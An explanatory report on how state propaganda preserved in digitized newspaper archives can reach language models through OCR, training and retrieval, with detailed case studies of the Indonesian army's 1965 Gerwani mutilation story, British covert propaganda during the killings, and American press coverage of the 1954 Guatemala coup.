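# Old State Propaganda in Digitized Archives and How Language Models Handle It

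## What legacy state propaganda is and how it reaches a language model

Legacy state propaganda consists of claims that a state once issued, planted or dictated to serve its own ends, and that survive in texts that do not mark them as propaganda. Old newspapers, government papers and reference works can contain it, and many library collections hold some, as the information scientist Don Fallis notes in *What Is Disinformation?* (2015). Libraries now digitize such texts. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of digital text and also look up documents when they answer questions. A claim that a ministry fed to the press sixty years ago can therefore reappear in an answer today, with no sign of its origin.

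One example comes from Indonesia, where plotters killed six generals and a lieutenant on 1 October 1965. By 11 October, army newspapers and the civilian papers still in print were reporting that communist women had gouged out the victims' eyes and mutilated their genitals. The autopsy reports, which the scholar Benedict Anderson published in 1987, record no such injuries. The judges of IPT 1965, a people's tribunal that sat in The Hague in 2015, concluded that the story was entirely false, but anyone who opens the original newspapers will still find it reported as news.

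### Propaganda, disinformation and honest error

Scholars of communication tend to define propaganda by its purpose, although in everyday speech the word means lies. Jowett and O'Donnell's *Propaganda & Persuasion* (2015) defines it as a deliberate and systematic attempt to shape what people perceive, think and do, in a way that serves the propagandist. By this definition, propaganda need not be false. Jowett and O'Donnell count John Ford's wartime film *The Battle of Midway* as propaganda because he designed it to strengthen Americans' belief in the war, even though he filmed the real battle and nobody hid who had made the film. The American Historical Association's *What Is Propaganda?* (1944) likewise recognizes both honest and deceitful propaganda.

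Misinformation is inaccurate information, whatever its cause. Disinformation is narrower. Fallis defines it as misleading information that has the function of misleading someone. Usually it has that function because someone intends to mislead, but Fallis also includes cases where the source sincerely believes the claim and keeps profiting from other people's false beliefs, as some websites do with conspiracy theories. The 1948 *Chicago Tribune* headline "Dewey Defeats Truman" was an honest error rather than disinformation, because the editors believed it and stood to gain nothing from a mistake.

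Most cases can be sorted by whether the issuer knew the claim was false and whether it hid its involvement in the text. The usual vocabulary combines these two distinctions, which are better kept separate. Jowett and O'Donnell grade propaganda by colour: white propaganda names its source correctly and tends to be accurate, black propaganda conceals or fakes its source and spreads lies, and gray propaganda falls somewhere between. (American Foreign Relations' *Propaganda* uses the same colours for the source alone.) A scale that combines source and accuracy has no obvious place for a lie that a government tells under its own name, yet two of the papers that carried the mutilation story were openly military newspapers.

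In covert propaganda, the issuer hides the message's true origin from the reader, because audiences accept a message more readily when it does not look like an official statement. Jowett and O'Donnell recount how a KGB officer who defected in Rangoon in 1959 described the routine. Moscow sent drafts, his department translated them into Burmese and placed them in local papers as the work of Burmese authors, and Soviet broadcasts then quoted them as Burmese opinion. A librarian could accurately record the newspaper, date and printed byline of one of those articles, and the record would still not show that the article came from Moscow.

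Whether concealing the source is enough to make something propaganda is disputed. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined ready-made television news items that two federal agencies had produced, with hired "reporters" and scripts for the station's anchor. Viewers had no way of knowing that the government had made them. GAO's *Video News Releases* (2005) treats the concealment as the critical element, even when the content is unobjectionable, and does not accept that telling the station is sufficient. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel disagreed. Its *Whether Appropriations May Be Used for Informational Video News Releases* holds that propaganda has to advocate something, so hiding the source of purely informational material does not make it propaganda. The Justice Department's lawyers seem to have the better case on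 the meaning of the word, but GAO's concern applies to archives whatever the material is called, because a reader who does not know that a government wrote an article lacks the most obvious reason to check it.

A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Fallis gives the example of a television commercial in which one roach killer outperformed a rival brand, but the roaches had been bred to resist the rival's poison. A ministry does much the same when it publishes accurate figures for the enemy's atrocities and none for its own. For such texts, the first of the two questions has to become whether the issuer knew that readers would come away with a false belief.

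A false report can be disinformation even if its author believed it. A provincial editor who trusted the army in October 1965 and reprinted its story would have made an honest mistake, but the story would still be disinformation. Fallis says the same of a lie that a press secretary innocently passes on for an employer, because someone further up means it to mislead. Nobody behind the *Tribune* headline meant to mislead. The question is therefore whether the person who originated the claim knew it was false, and that may not be the person whose name is on the page.

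An honest newspaper can also spread propaganda when it quotes a lying official. "The minister said that the rebels burned the village" can be true even if the rebels burned nothing, because the reporter vouches only for the minister's words. A later writer who shortens the sentence to "the rebels burned the village" drops the attribution and repeats the lie as fact.

### What makes it "legacy"

Propaganda becomes legacy propaganda when its purpose has lapsed, the text survives, and later scholarship has changed the account. Before D-Day, the Allies produced fraudulent military reports and fake radio traffic to convince the Germans that a large force in East Anglia would attack Calais. That purpose lapsed in 1944. A copy of such a report in a box of wartime papers would look like any other report, and a reader would need the historical literature on the deception to know it was fraudulent.

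Legacy state propaganda has often only partly lapsed. Indonesia's army no longer needs the mutilation story to launch a purge, but IPT 1965 found that the official version of the events was still circulating half a century later.

On Fallis's account, an old propaganda page is still disinformation even if nobody now intends anything by it. He calls disinformation a "historical" concept because a text's status depends on how it came to be misleading, just as a perfect copy of *The Starry Night* is not a genuine Van Gogh because Van Gogh did not paint it. Simion's *Knowledge and disinformation* (2023) requires neither falsehood nor intent. It defines content as disinformation in a given context if, under normal conditions, it has a disposition to generate ignorance there. By that standard, a newspaper page from 1965 is harmless in a seminar on army propaganda, where everyone knows what it is,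 but becomes disinformation when a program extracts the story and presents it as fact to someone who doesn't know its source. Simion's account is the better guide to the harm that digitized texts can do, while Fallis's explains why nobody can spot the problem from the wording alone.

The requirement that scholarship has changed the account limits any list of legacy propaganda to claims that historians have already exposed. Anderson found the autopsy reports by chance, two decades after the killings, among the papers of a trial. Other planted claims presumably remain undetected because nobody has found the documents that would expose them.

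### From the printed page to the answer

A digitized archive is a collection of documents that an institution has scanned and made available electronically. It typically holds an image of each page, the text that software has extracted from the image, and a catalogue record with details such as title, place and date. Large digitized newspaper archives include the Library of Congress's Chronicling America and the press portal of Gallica, the digital library of the French national library.

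A scanned page is an image, so its text can't be searched until optical character recognition (OCR) identifies the character each printed shape represents. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done for 1,473,635 newspaper pages from the Boston Public Library, published between 1795 and 1930. A small model first cut each page into rectangular blocks, about 56 per page. OCR programs transcribed the blocks one at a time. Other programs then sorted the blocks into articles, advertisements and other categories, and worked out their reading order. The result was 16.3 billion tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that language models process.

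Worn or damaged print causes OCR errors. Tesseract, a long-established OCR program, read part of a faded notice about storage rooms as "Ste age Revs s may he found". A newer system, a language model that takes images as input, produced "Storage-Rooms may be found" by filling in the missing letters with a likely guess. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that this guesswork can also introduce wrong words. Neither program checks whether the notice is true, so better OCR also makes false stories easier to find and cleaner to train on.

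When a newspaper page is cut into blocks, a headline stays with its article, but the masthead, with the newspaper's name and date, becomes a separate block. The Boston dataset keeps the newspaper's identifier and the date in fields next to the text. Someone who trains a model on the article text alone will leave out the source label, meaning the information on who issued a text, when and where.

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict each token in a very large collection of text from the ones before it. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented the whole process for an open model in *Olmo 3*. They pretrained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including academic PDFs that OCR software had converted to plain text. The entire Boston collection would come to less than 0.3 percent of that. They then trained the model on 100 billion tokens of more specialized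 text, in a shorter phase that developers call midtraining.

Post-training then turns this text predictor into a model that answers users. It often uses orders of magnitude less data than pretraining, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025). For *Olmo 3*, it consisted of fine-tuning on example answers, then preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well, for instance by passing an automatic check. Other developers use a different order. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six pretrained models with their post-trained versions and reports that post-training changes how models "read out" what they represent. If so, a model could learn both the old story and its refutation during pretraining, and post-training would affect which one a user gets.

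Retrieval happens when a user asks a question. A search program selects documents, and the system gives them to the model along with the user's words, without changing the model itself. An archive page can reach an answer this way even if no developer ever trained on it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) points out that present-day state media is already common both in the web text that developers train on and in the text that retrieval systems search.

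Treating a text as authoritative means going from "this page states it" to "it happened" with no further grounds. What that would look like depends on the stage. In pretraining, the quantity that the model learns to reduce is, for a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ,

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

or in words, how badly it predicted each token given the earlier ones. No term in the sum stands for truth. A model would be treating the army's account as authoritative if training on pages that state it flatly left the model likely to state it flatly too. Developers could add to the effect through their choice of data. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, repeated documents according to a measure of quality, and a measure that rewarded orderly prose would favour a well-edited newspaper whether or not its stories were true.

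In post-training, the authority would be the standard that developers use to grade answers. If the answer key came from a reference work that had adopted a state's version of events, training would reward the model for repeating that version and not for correcting it. A grader who prefers any answer that cites a government document would have a similar effect.

Evaluations of retrieval should check whether the answer attributes a claim to its source or asserts it as fact. The right behaviour depends on the question. If someone asks what Jakarta's newspapers printed in October 1965, the answer should include the mutilation story, and the old page is the best evidence of what was printed. The same page is very weak evidence of how the generals died compared with the autopsy reports.

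## Indonesia 1965: the army's account of the coup and the killings

In 1965 President Sukarno governed Indonesia by balancing two rivals, the army and the Indonesian Communist Party (PKI). The PKI claimed 3.5 million members, more than any communist party outside China and the Soviet Union, and Sukarno was leaning toward it. According to rumours in Jakarta, a "Council of Generals" would seize power on 5 October with CIA backing. A 2018 New York Review of Books essay surveying recent scholarship concludes that the army and the PKI's leaders each hoped to destroy the other and take power, using Sukarno as cover.

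Early on 1 October, soldiers who called themselves the 30 September Movement went to the homes of the army's top generals and killed three of them there. They took three others and a lieutenant to Lubang Buaya, beside an air base on the edge of Jakarta, shot them and threw all seven bodies down a well. The Movement, led by Lieutenant Colonel Untung of the palace guard, announced over the radio that it had seized power. It claimed to be preventing a coup by the generals. It collapsed almost at once. Major General Suharto, who commanded the army's strategic reserve and whom the kidnappers had left alone, controlled the city by six that evening (Hall 2025, *The stiletto and the bludgeon*, Inside Indonesia).

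Suharto blamed the PKI. Over the next six months, soldiers and allied militias killed roughly half a million people and detained about a million more. In March 1966 Suharto made Sukarno sign over his powers, and stayed in charge for thirty-two years. Throughout, the people who first issued the account of 1 October could punish anyone in Indonesia who contradicted it.

### How the army took over the news

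By the evening of 1 October, the army had suppressed the left-wing press, and by the end of the day it held the state radio and television. According to Benedict Anderson's introduction to the autopsy reports, which IPT 1965 reprints, Indonesians depended for news of the seven deaths largely on two military newspapers, *Angkatan Bersendjata* ("The Armed Forces") and *Berita Yudha* ("War News"), and on the armed forces' information service, which supplied them both. Several civilian papers kept publishing but soon followed the army's lead. Within weeks the army controlled virtually all of the country's media, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Australia's Role in the 1965-66 Communist Massacres in Indonesia*.

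The army blamed the PKI before it could have investigated. Saskia Wieringa, in Inside Indonesia's *Denial of the Indonesian genocide* (2025), cites the historian Jess Melvin's finding that Suharto was calling the Movement a failed communist coup before anyone knew what had happened to the generals. On 5 October, the day of the generals' funeral, the army published a 130-page book accusing the PKI of masterminding everything. The historian John Roosa noted the book's date, and *Kenjataan2 ("Facts")*, on the website Deception in High Places, repeats it. Four days is barely enough time to print a book of that length, let alone to establish who planned a conspiracy.

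With the left-wing papers gone, any collection of Jakarta newspapers from those months will mostly hold the army's side of the story.

### The Gerwani story and the autopsies

Anderson traced the growth of the mutilation story through the newspapers. On 5 October *Angkatan Bersendjata* printed blurred photographs of the decomposing bodies and wrote of torture in general terms. *Berita Yudha* quoted Suharto as saying that savage torture was obvious to anyone who had seen the bodies. On 7 October *Angkatan Bersendjata* reported that the killers had gouged out the eyes of General Yani, the army's commander. *Berita Yudha* repeated this two days later and added that his face had been found in a piece of black cloth. On 10 October *Berita Yudha* cited eyewitnesses who said that some of the victims had also lost their genitals. Gerwani, the women's organization affiliated with the PKI, first appeared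 in the story on 11 October, when *Angkatan Bersendjata* claimed that its members had used the lieutenant, Tendean, for target practice.

On 6 November the armed forces' information service gave the whole press the supposed confession of a Mrs Djamilah, whom it described as a pregnant fifteen-year-old Gerwani leader. It said that armed men from the Movement had handed out penknives and razors to a hundred women, who slashed the captured generals' genitals. Ten days later *Angkatan Bersendjata* printed a confession that contradicted hers. A man named Suparno said that the killers had simply shot five of the seven victims, and that the other two had suffered nothing worse than blows from rifle butts before they were killed. The paper's coverage did not visibly change, and on 13 December it claimed that Gerwani women had danced naked at Lubang Buaya under the direction of the PKI's leader, D.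 N. Aidit.

Suharto himself had ordered the autopsies. Two army doctors and three civilian forensic specialists worked from 4:30 p.m. on 4 October until 12:30 a.m. The first newspaper reports of torture had probably gone to press before they finished, but every report of injuries to the eyes and genitals came later.

The doctors found no gouged eyes. All seven penises were intact, and the doctors even recorded that four of the men were circumcised and three were not. Six of the men had died of gunshot wounds. The seventh, General Harjono, had a long, deep cut in the abdomen of the kind a bayonet makes. Most of the other injuries came from blunt blows to places such as wrists, shins and skulls. Anderson thought rifle butts or the 36-foot fall down a stone-lined well were more likely causes of these than torture.

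The autopsies were limited because the doctors examined the bodies only from the outside, after more than three days of tropical heat. Their report on Yani describes his eyeballs as liquefied and protruding. Someone who saw this when the body came out of the well might have mistaken it for an injury, which could have started the talk of gouging. But decay doesn't explain the stories about the razors or the hundred women, and Suharto very probably had the doctors' findings within a day or so.

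On 12 December 1965 Sukarno scolded journalists for exaggerating and told them that the doctors had seen no mutilation of eyes or genitals. Anderson cited a newspaper from the following day for the speech. The autopsy reports, which came from the Indonesian government's own files, took much longer to emerge. According to The Conversation's *Ben Anderson's works on Indonesia challenged Suharto's military rule*, the researcher George Kahin asked Jakarta for documents on the Movement in 1967. Nine years later, Cornell University's library received several kilograms of military trial records, with the autopsy reports in an appendix to one of the trials. The Indonesian magazine Tempo later obtained its own 29-page copy and also found no case of gouging.

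Meanwhile the state had put the story into more lasting forms than newspapers. Nugroho Notosusanto, a general and historian, published a book giving the official account in December 1965 and revised it several times. In 1973 the government opened a monument at Lubang Buaya with a mural of the atrocities. A feature film, *The Treachery of the 30 September Movement*, followed in the 1980s. It shows the gouging and the genital mutilation in detail, and it became required viewing on each anniversary, especially in schools. The government also paid for school and university textbooks that told the same story. In 1991, four years after Anderson published the autopsies, the Armed Forces History Centre added a diorama of the torture to the monument.

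People acted on the story while the killings were still going on. One woman, who was fourteen in October 1965, told Indonesia's National Commission on Violence Against Women that soldiers had seized her and other women and screamed that the PKI had trained the women to mutilate bodies. The soldiers kept them naked for two nights. Wieringa reports that "new Gerwani" is still an insult for women activists.

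### Britain's newsletter and Australia's radio

Britain had its own quarrel with Sukarno. Since 1963 Indonesia had been waging a low-level war, Konfrontasi ("Confrontation"), against the new British-backed federation of Malaysia, and the PKI supported the war. In January 1965 the Information Research Department (IRD), the Foreign Office's secret propaganda unit, set up a team of about ten people in a house in Singapore, under Ed Wynne. Their main job was to write a newsletter, *Kenjataan2* ("Facts"), every two weeks and pass it off as the work of disillusioned Indonesian patriots abroad.

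Deception in High Places describes in detail the files that the journalist Nicholas Gilby found in the UK National Archives, which show how thorough the disguise was. An Indonesian exile translated the text, and the team kept a card index of new expressions to keep the language current. They made the layout untidy so that it would look like the work of amateurs. They also invented the columnists, who included a "sage gentleman" and two chatty students. Copies went from Singapore to fourteen stations of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) across Asia, including Hong Kong, Tokyo and Manila. Officers there posted them to Indonesia with local stamps, in envelopes addressed on the kind of typewriter common in that country.

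Circulation was small. Gilby's guide gives about 1,500 recipients, described in the files as "personages of influence", and Hall gives a range of 800 to 1,500. The budget started at £30,000 a year and later rose to £85,000. Wynne's team had produced 21 issues by January 1966. Production ended in June 1966 according to Hall, and in August according to Gilby. Hall says British radio propaganda continued until August, which may explain the difference.

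On 8 October 1965 London ordered a special issue about the coup. Wynne sent it to Manila on 11 October and to Tokyo the next day, and expected it to reach readers in the week of the 18th. It denies calling for violence and, in the same sentence, demands that "this Communist cancer be cut out of the body of the State". In late November, issue 20 told readers that the PKI was massacring men, women and children, when it was the army and its militias that were doing so. Issue 23, in early January, retold Mrs Djamilah's confession from the *Jakarta Daily Mail* without mentioning that the army ran the paper. A recipient could easily have taken it for confirmation from independent Indonesians overseas. This is source laundering, in which a claim loses its origin as people repeat it and comes to look like neutral information.

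Norman Reddaway, who coordinated British propaganda from Singapore, called the newsletter his "stiletto" and the foreign press his "bludgeon". The British embassy in Jakarta collected stories, largely from the Indonesian military papers, and sent them to Singapore, where officials briefed selected foreign journalists. Indonesian media then repeated the stories with the authority of a foreign source. Oliver (2000), in *How we lied to put a killer in power*, quotes a July 1966 letter in which Reddaway boasted to the ambassador, Andrew Gilchrist, that one story "went all over the world and back again", and that the BBC had put Gilchrist's information back into Indonesia almost instantly. One of these items claimed, with no apparent basis, that communists were planning to slaughter the citizens of Jakarta. Oliver names Reuters and the *Observer* among the outlets that carried planted stories.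 Reddaway may have exaggerated how far the stories travelled, since he was writing to a colleague about their joint success.

Journalists had few ways to check the army's account. Roland Challis, then the BBC's correspondent in Singapore, recalled that Sukarno had kept foreign reporters out of the country, so almost the only information available came from the British ambassador. *How we destroyed Sukarno*, which The Independent printed from a 1998 book by Paul Lashmar and James Oliver, quotes Challis and also reports that on 5 October a British official in Singapore advised London that Britain should do what it could "surreptitiously to blacken the PKI". The Foreign Office agreed and suggested PKI atrocities as a theme.

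Australia influenced coverage mainly by choosing what to broadcast. Radio Australia's signal was often stronger in Indonesia than those of local stations. *The Department of External Affairs, the ABC and Reporting* (Najjarine and Cottle, 2003) uses diplomatic cables to show how Australia's ambassador, Keith Shann, tried to steer the station's coverage. In November an officer from the Indonesian army's information section asked Shann for broadcasts that showed Muslim and Christian youth groups acting alongside the army, and asked that nobody call the army "rightist". Shann passed the requests to Canberra and commented that he could live with most of them, "even if we have to be a bit dishonest for a while". On 18 October, a senior official in Canberra had already recommended that the station highlight well-sourced reports that discredited the PKI. Checking each report for accuracy would therefore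 not have revealed the policy behind them.

### What foreign newspapers printed about the killings

Someone who relied on the newspapers of the time could easily have missed the massacre. For *Witness denied*, Tanter (2002) read every issue of Melbourne's two morning dailies from October 1965 to the end of August 1966. Both ran stories on Indonesia almost every day, but in those eleven months the *Sun News-Pictorial* published only five articles that mentioned the killing of communists, apart from one long report. On 9 March 1966 one of its columnists referred in passing to "Moslem extremists who butchered some 300,000 of their Communist countrymen", as if readers already knew, though they could not have learned it from the *Sun*. The long report, by its correspondent Frank Palmos, appeared on 5 August and opened with a death toll of more than a million.

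*The Age* had printed an eyewitness account much earlier, on 20 January 1966. It was by Robert Macklin, who with his wife had seen four villages in Bali where every adult man was dead. The editors put it in the back of the paper, beside the cattle prices. In *Australian reporting of the Indonesian killings of 1965-66*, Tapsell similarly judged the *Sydney Morning Herald*'s coverage to be "both limited and distorted".

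American papers published more, and some of their coverage was good. In the *Boston Globe* of 4 March 1966, Joseph Kraft wrote that about 300,000 people had died since November and asked why nobody in the United States seemed concerned. C. L. Sulzberger ranked the killings among history's worst massacres in the *New York Times* of 13 April, under the headline "When a Nation Runs Amok". Seymour Topping's report in the same paper on 24 August gave a much better account of who was responsible. Topping, who had travelled through the country, wrote that soldiers usually carried out the executions in Central Java, while in East Java and Bali the army and police incited civilians to kill.

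Reporters later disagreed about why there had been so little coverage. A journalist who had covered Indonesia for *The Age* told Tanter that it had been nearly impossible to leave Jakarta. Topping called this "simply untrue". Three correspondents, including Palmos and Challis, recall in a clip on Australian Screen that stories they filed never appeared.

The Southeast Asia correspondent of *The Age* wrote hundreds of sentences about Indonesian politics in this period, but only one mentioned the killings. It referred to violence that "swept Indonesia" and "resulted in the death of thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands". Tanter's most useful observation is that the grammar of this sentence leaves out the killers. The sentence is accurate, but it fits the army's explanation, a wave of popular fury, better than it fits what Topping found.

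### The record, claim by claim

Historians no longer take the mutilation story seriously. Roosa calls all of it a fabrication, and the autopsies leave little room for another view.

The army's claim about who planned the coup took far longer to resolve, because part of it was true. In early 1966 Anderson and Ruth McVey, both at Cornell, privately circulated an analysis that became known as the Cornell Paper. They rejected the idea that the PKI was behind the Movement and explained the coup as a conflict within the army. Partly to counter them, the CIA later released a study it had completed in 1968, which echoed the army's version. For years scholars and officials took one side or the other. According to The New York Review of Books, both documents were wrong.

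Roosa's *Pretext for Mass Murder* (2006) was the first book to examine Aidit's role closely. It argues that Aidit worked with a few left-leaning officers through a clandestine group, without telling the party's politburo or members. The historian Robert Cribb also describes a joint conspiracy between Untung's officers and a small circle around Aidit. The size of this circle is uncertain. IPT 1965 cites the politburo's archivist, Iskandar Subekti, who said that the politburo had agreed in August to give the officers "political support". Even in Subekti's version, the plotters did not try to mobilize the party's roughly three million members, and the hundreds of thousands who later died for belonging to the party knew nothing of the plan.

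The historian Taomo Zhou found Chinese minutes of a meeting in Beijing on 5 August 1965, at which Aidit told Mao Zedong of a plan for a military committee. The committee would have a left-wing majority but include a few moderates so that right-wing commanders would not oppose it immediately. Zhou reads this as a description of the coming Movement. Geoffrey Robinson, a historian of the massacres, accepts that Zhou may be right but thinks Aidit may only have been explaining what the party would do if Sukarno died.

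A sceptic who rejected everything the army printed about the coup would have been wrong about Aidit, as Anderson and McVey were. Knowing that a source lies is a good reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show that each of its claims is false.

The army said that ordinary Indonesians, outraged by the generals' murder, had carried out the killings in a frenzy that soldiers could not contain. An official Fact Finding Commission gave the same explanation in 1966. Marshall Green, the US ambassador during the killings, attributed them in a 1990 memoir to rural Indonesians' abhorrence of communism and left the army out of his explanation.

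The army's own documents contradict its claim that the killings came from popular anger. In 2010 Jess Melvin obtained photocopies of 3,000 army documents from a government archive in Banda Aceh. Melvin's *The Army and the Indonesian Genocide* uses them together with the Aceh commander's annual report for 1965, which had ended up in a Dutch library. The records show that the commander, Ishak Djuarsa, travelled from town to town. At each stop he denounced the PKI, organized a demonstration, and oversaw the creation of militias and death squads and then the killing. The killing usually began with the public execution of well-known communists and widened into mass round-ups. The death squads mostly came at night and collected their victims from detention centres run by the army, and popular anger cannot explain how they got access.

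Melvin's documents cover Aceh and neighbouring provinces, but much of the killing took place in Java and Bali, a gap that Robinson's work partly fills. Robinson's *Down to the Very Roots* (2017) observes that the violence began and ended at very different times in different regions, yet took much the same form everywhere, with vigilantes or death squads at its centre. If it had been a spontaneous reaction to the generals' deaths, we would expect outbreaks at about the same time, in forms that varied with local habits. In *The Killing Season* (2018), Robinson concludes that all the evidence "points to the army as the chief instigator and organizer of the violence".

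Cables from American diplomats support this for Java. In early November 1965 the US embassy reported that army commandos in Central Java were training and arming Muslim youths and would "keep them out in front" against the PKI. On 13 November it passed on a police official's estimate that civilian groups were killing 50 to 100 PKI members every night in East and Central Java, with the army's blessing. Many civilians did kill, some eagerly, so the official account has a basis in what people saw, but it omits who armed them and who handed over the prisoners.

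| Claim | Who issued it | Main evidence | Where historians stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerwani women gouged out the generals' eyes and cut their genitals | Army newspapers and the armed forces' information service, October to December 1965 | The autopsy reports record no such injuries | False |
| The PKI as a whole planned the coup | The army, from the first days; the CIA's 1968 study echoed it | The plotters worked in secret and never mobilized the party's members | False, though how much the politburo knew is unclear |
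| Some PKI leaders took part | The army, as part of the larger claim | Roosa's research, testimony from surviving participants, and possibly Zhou's minutes | True of Aidit and a small circle |
| The killings were spontaneous popular anger | The Fact Finding Commission of 1966 and later official histories | Melvin's Aceh documents, Robinson's regional comparison and US cables | False: civilians took part, but the army instigated and organized the killing |

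### What remains in dispute

Nobody knows how many people died. In January 1966 Sukarno put the figure at 87,000, and a Foreign Office memorandum included estimates as high as 100,000. The following month Gilchrist suggested 400,000 to the Swedish ambassador, who found the number incredible, toured Central and East Java, and came back convinced that it was far too low. Zurbuchen notes that later estimates run from 100,000 to a million. IPT 1965 considers 400,000 to 500,000 most likely, and the UCLA International Institute uses 500,000. "About half a million" is a fair short answer if the range is given with it, because official secrecy in Indonesia has prevented a proper count.

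It is also unclear whether the army intended killing on this scale from the start, and Melvin leaves the question open. The orders of early October called for the annihilation of the 30 September Movement, and the target widened to the entire PKI only over the following weeks.

Some writers suspect that Suharto knew of the plot beforehand. Wieringa points out that Suharto blamed the communists suspiciously early, and that Untung and another of the Movement's leaders had visited him in the preceding months. This is suggestive, but both men had served with him in the war against the Dutch, so the visits could have an innocent explanation. Wieringa acknowledges that there has never been a thorough investigation. Accounts of Chinese arms also conflict. Deception in High Places credits Zhou with showing that China supplied some weapons for a planned workers' and peasants' militia in 1965, whereas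 The New York Review of Books, drawing on Zhou and Roosa, reports that China sent none.

How much foreign involvement mattered is the hardest question, because the files document what officials wanted much better than what they achieved. In December 1964 a senior Foreign Office official hoped to create conditions in which the PKI would "show their hand prematurely" and give the army a reason to retaliate. Declassified UK's *'Ruthless terror'* reports that on 5 October 1965 Gilchrist reminded London of his belief that "a little shooting in Indonesia" was essential to effective change. Poulgrain (2021), in *Did 'Fake News' Lead to 1965 Indonesia Bloodletting?*, goes much further and argues that a British and American disinformation operation in June 1965 led directly to the generals' deaths. Peter Dale Scott, whose *Still Uninvestigated After 50 Years* appeared in 2015, has argued for American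 involvement since the 1970s. Hall, who worked from the newly released IRD files, finds no evidence that Britain was involved in the events of 1 October. Hall's position is safer on present evidence, although the CIA and MI6 still hold records that could change that.

Propaganda may have mattered more once the killing had begun. In November 1965 the Foreign Office thought its output might have contributed "marginally" to keeping the generals going. Derek Tonkin, who worked on Indonesia there then, later described the Foreign Office's part as almost invisible. Gilby thinks the newsletter had more effect than its tiny circulation suggests, because it reached influential people who had little other foreign news and it seemed to come from fellow Indonesians. The historian David Easter's *Keep the Indonesian pot boiling* concludes only that Western propaganda "may have encouraged" the mass killings.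 Easter adds that the army's leaders didn't seem to need much encouragement. The dates fit that view, since killings in Aceh had started by 7 October and the special issue of *Kenjataan2* reached Indonesia more than a week later.

The United States also supplied communications equipment in October 1965 and money in December, both documented in telegrams released in 2001. More State Department records followed in 2017. Indonesia at Melbourne's *Telegrams confirm scale of US complicity in 1965 genocide* treats American complicity as already established by historians, and stresses that US officials wanted the army to continue even after it was plainly meeting no resistance. The judges of IPT 1965 found the United States, Britain and Australia complicit, but none of the three governments took part, so nobody presented their side. The judges still doubted that the small arms and radios had changed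 the outcome, and gave more weight to assurances that the United States would not object.

The strongest evidence of practical US help is the lists that Robert Martens, a political officer at the US embassy, handed over, which named thousands of PKI members. Martens told a journalist in 1990 that the lists had been "a big help to the army", but later objected that the names were those of leaders and were widely available. His claim that they were widely available is hard to accept, because Ambassador Green signed a telegram in 1966 reporting that Indonesian security officials were apparently using the lists and seemed to lack even the simplest information about the party's leadership.

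## Guatemala 1954: press coverage, covert propaganda and the official record

In June 1954, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) helped to overthrow President Jacobo Árbenz of Guatemala. Most American newspapers followed the US government's account of events, even though the government, unlike Indonesia's army, had no power to close newspapers that contradicted it. The government later published its own records of the coup in stages over two decades, and each release exposed gaps in the one before.

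### How Árbenz fell

Protests and an officers' revolt ended a long dictatorship in Guatemala in 1944. Árbenz, who had helped lead the revolt, won the presidency in 1950. In 1952 he began a land reform that took more than 200,000 acres from the United Fruit Company of Boston. His coalition included a small communist party, the PGT. The Eisenhower administration concluded that communism was gaining a base in the Americas and approved a covert operation, PBSUCCESS, to remove him.

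The historian Nick Cullather spent a year inside the CIA reconstructing the operation for the agency's staff. *Secret History* (Cullather, 1999) describes an invasion meant mainly to frighten the Guatemalan army's officers into turning on their president. Carlos Castillo Armas, the exiled officer who led it, had 480 men against an army of 5,000, and the planners did not expect him to defeat it.

The invasion began on 18 June and went badly for the rebels. Police in El Salvador arrested one column before it reached the border. Thirty soldiers under a lieutenant routed a column of 122 at the town of Gualán, and at Puerto Barrios policemen and dock workers drove off the largest force. But the troops that Árbenz had sent to Zacapa to crush the rebels stayed in their barracks. Their officers feared that US Marines would invade if they defeated Castillo Armas. On 25 June Árbenz learned that the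 army would march on the capital unless he stepped down, and he resigned on 27 June. Five juntas followed in eleven days, while the US ambassador, John Peurifoy, pressed the colonels to accept Castillo Armas, which they eventually did.

### What American readers saw

*The United States Media and the Guatemalan Coup d'etat of 1954* (Day, 2000) examines coverage in the *New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, the *Christian Science Monitor* and *The Nation*. All five had a chance to uncover the plot in January 1954, because Árbenz announced it. A Panamanian diplomat who carried messages for the CIA's agents had been passing their contents to the Guatemalan government. On 29 and 30 January, the government correctly accused Nicaragua's dictator and a "Northern government" of planning a coup, and released documents that set out the plan in detail. But it had only the gist of the messages, not the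 originals, so it forged letterheads, badly enough that journalists became suspicious.

On 8 February, *Time* called the affair "a sort of Reichstag fire in reverse, masterminded in Moscow". Sydney Gruson of the *New York Times* wrote that the accusation "had for its primary aim the frightening of the opposition". Searches of American newspapers from that winter will therefore turn up an accurate warning of a covert operation dismissed as a communist trick. The forgeries gave reporters a fair reason for distrusting the documents, but not for failing to investigate the accusation. Cullather adds that critics had been attacking Eisenhower for doing too little about Guatemala, so reporters were looking for signs of inaction.

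On 15 May a Swedish freighter, the *Alfhem*, reached Guatemala with arms from communist Czechoslovakia. The *Washington Post* said that the threat of communist imperialism "is no longer academic". Secretary of State John Foster Dulles exaggerated the shipment and hinted that it would let Guatemala triple its army. The cargo included captured Nazi weapons, some still stamped with swastikas, and artillery with wooden wheels.

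Once the invasion had begun, the five publications no longer agreed. On 22 June the *New York Times* backed Washington's effort to keep the matter away from the United Nations, where Guatemala had appealed for help, and wrote that Russia "is in no way concerned". The same day Joseph Harsch argued in the *Christian Science Monitor* that the United States would be foolish to give up a method the Soviets used. His colleague William Frye was more critical, pointing out on 24 June that Washington had called it aggression when foreign-backed Koreans attacked other Koreans, but called it a civil war when a force of several nationalities crossed Guatemala's border. The paper called for a UN inquiry. *The Nation* condemned the coup too, but did not examine whether Árbenz's government was really communist until afterward.

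Day writes that none of the five publicly declared that the United States was involved, but that virtually all of them recognized it. These statements can both be true if the papers hinted at what they would not report. The coverage is hard to use now because readers who don't already know about PBSUCCESS may miss the hints.

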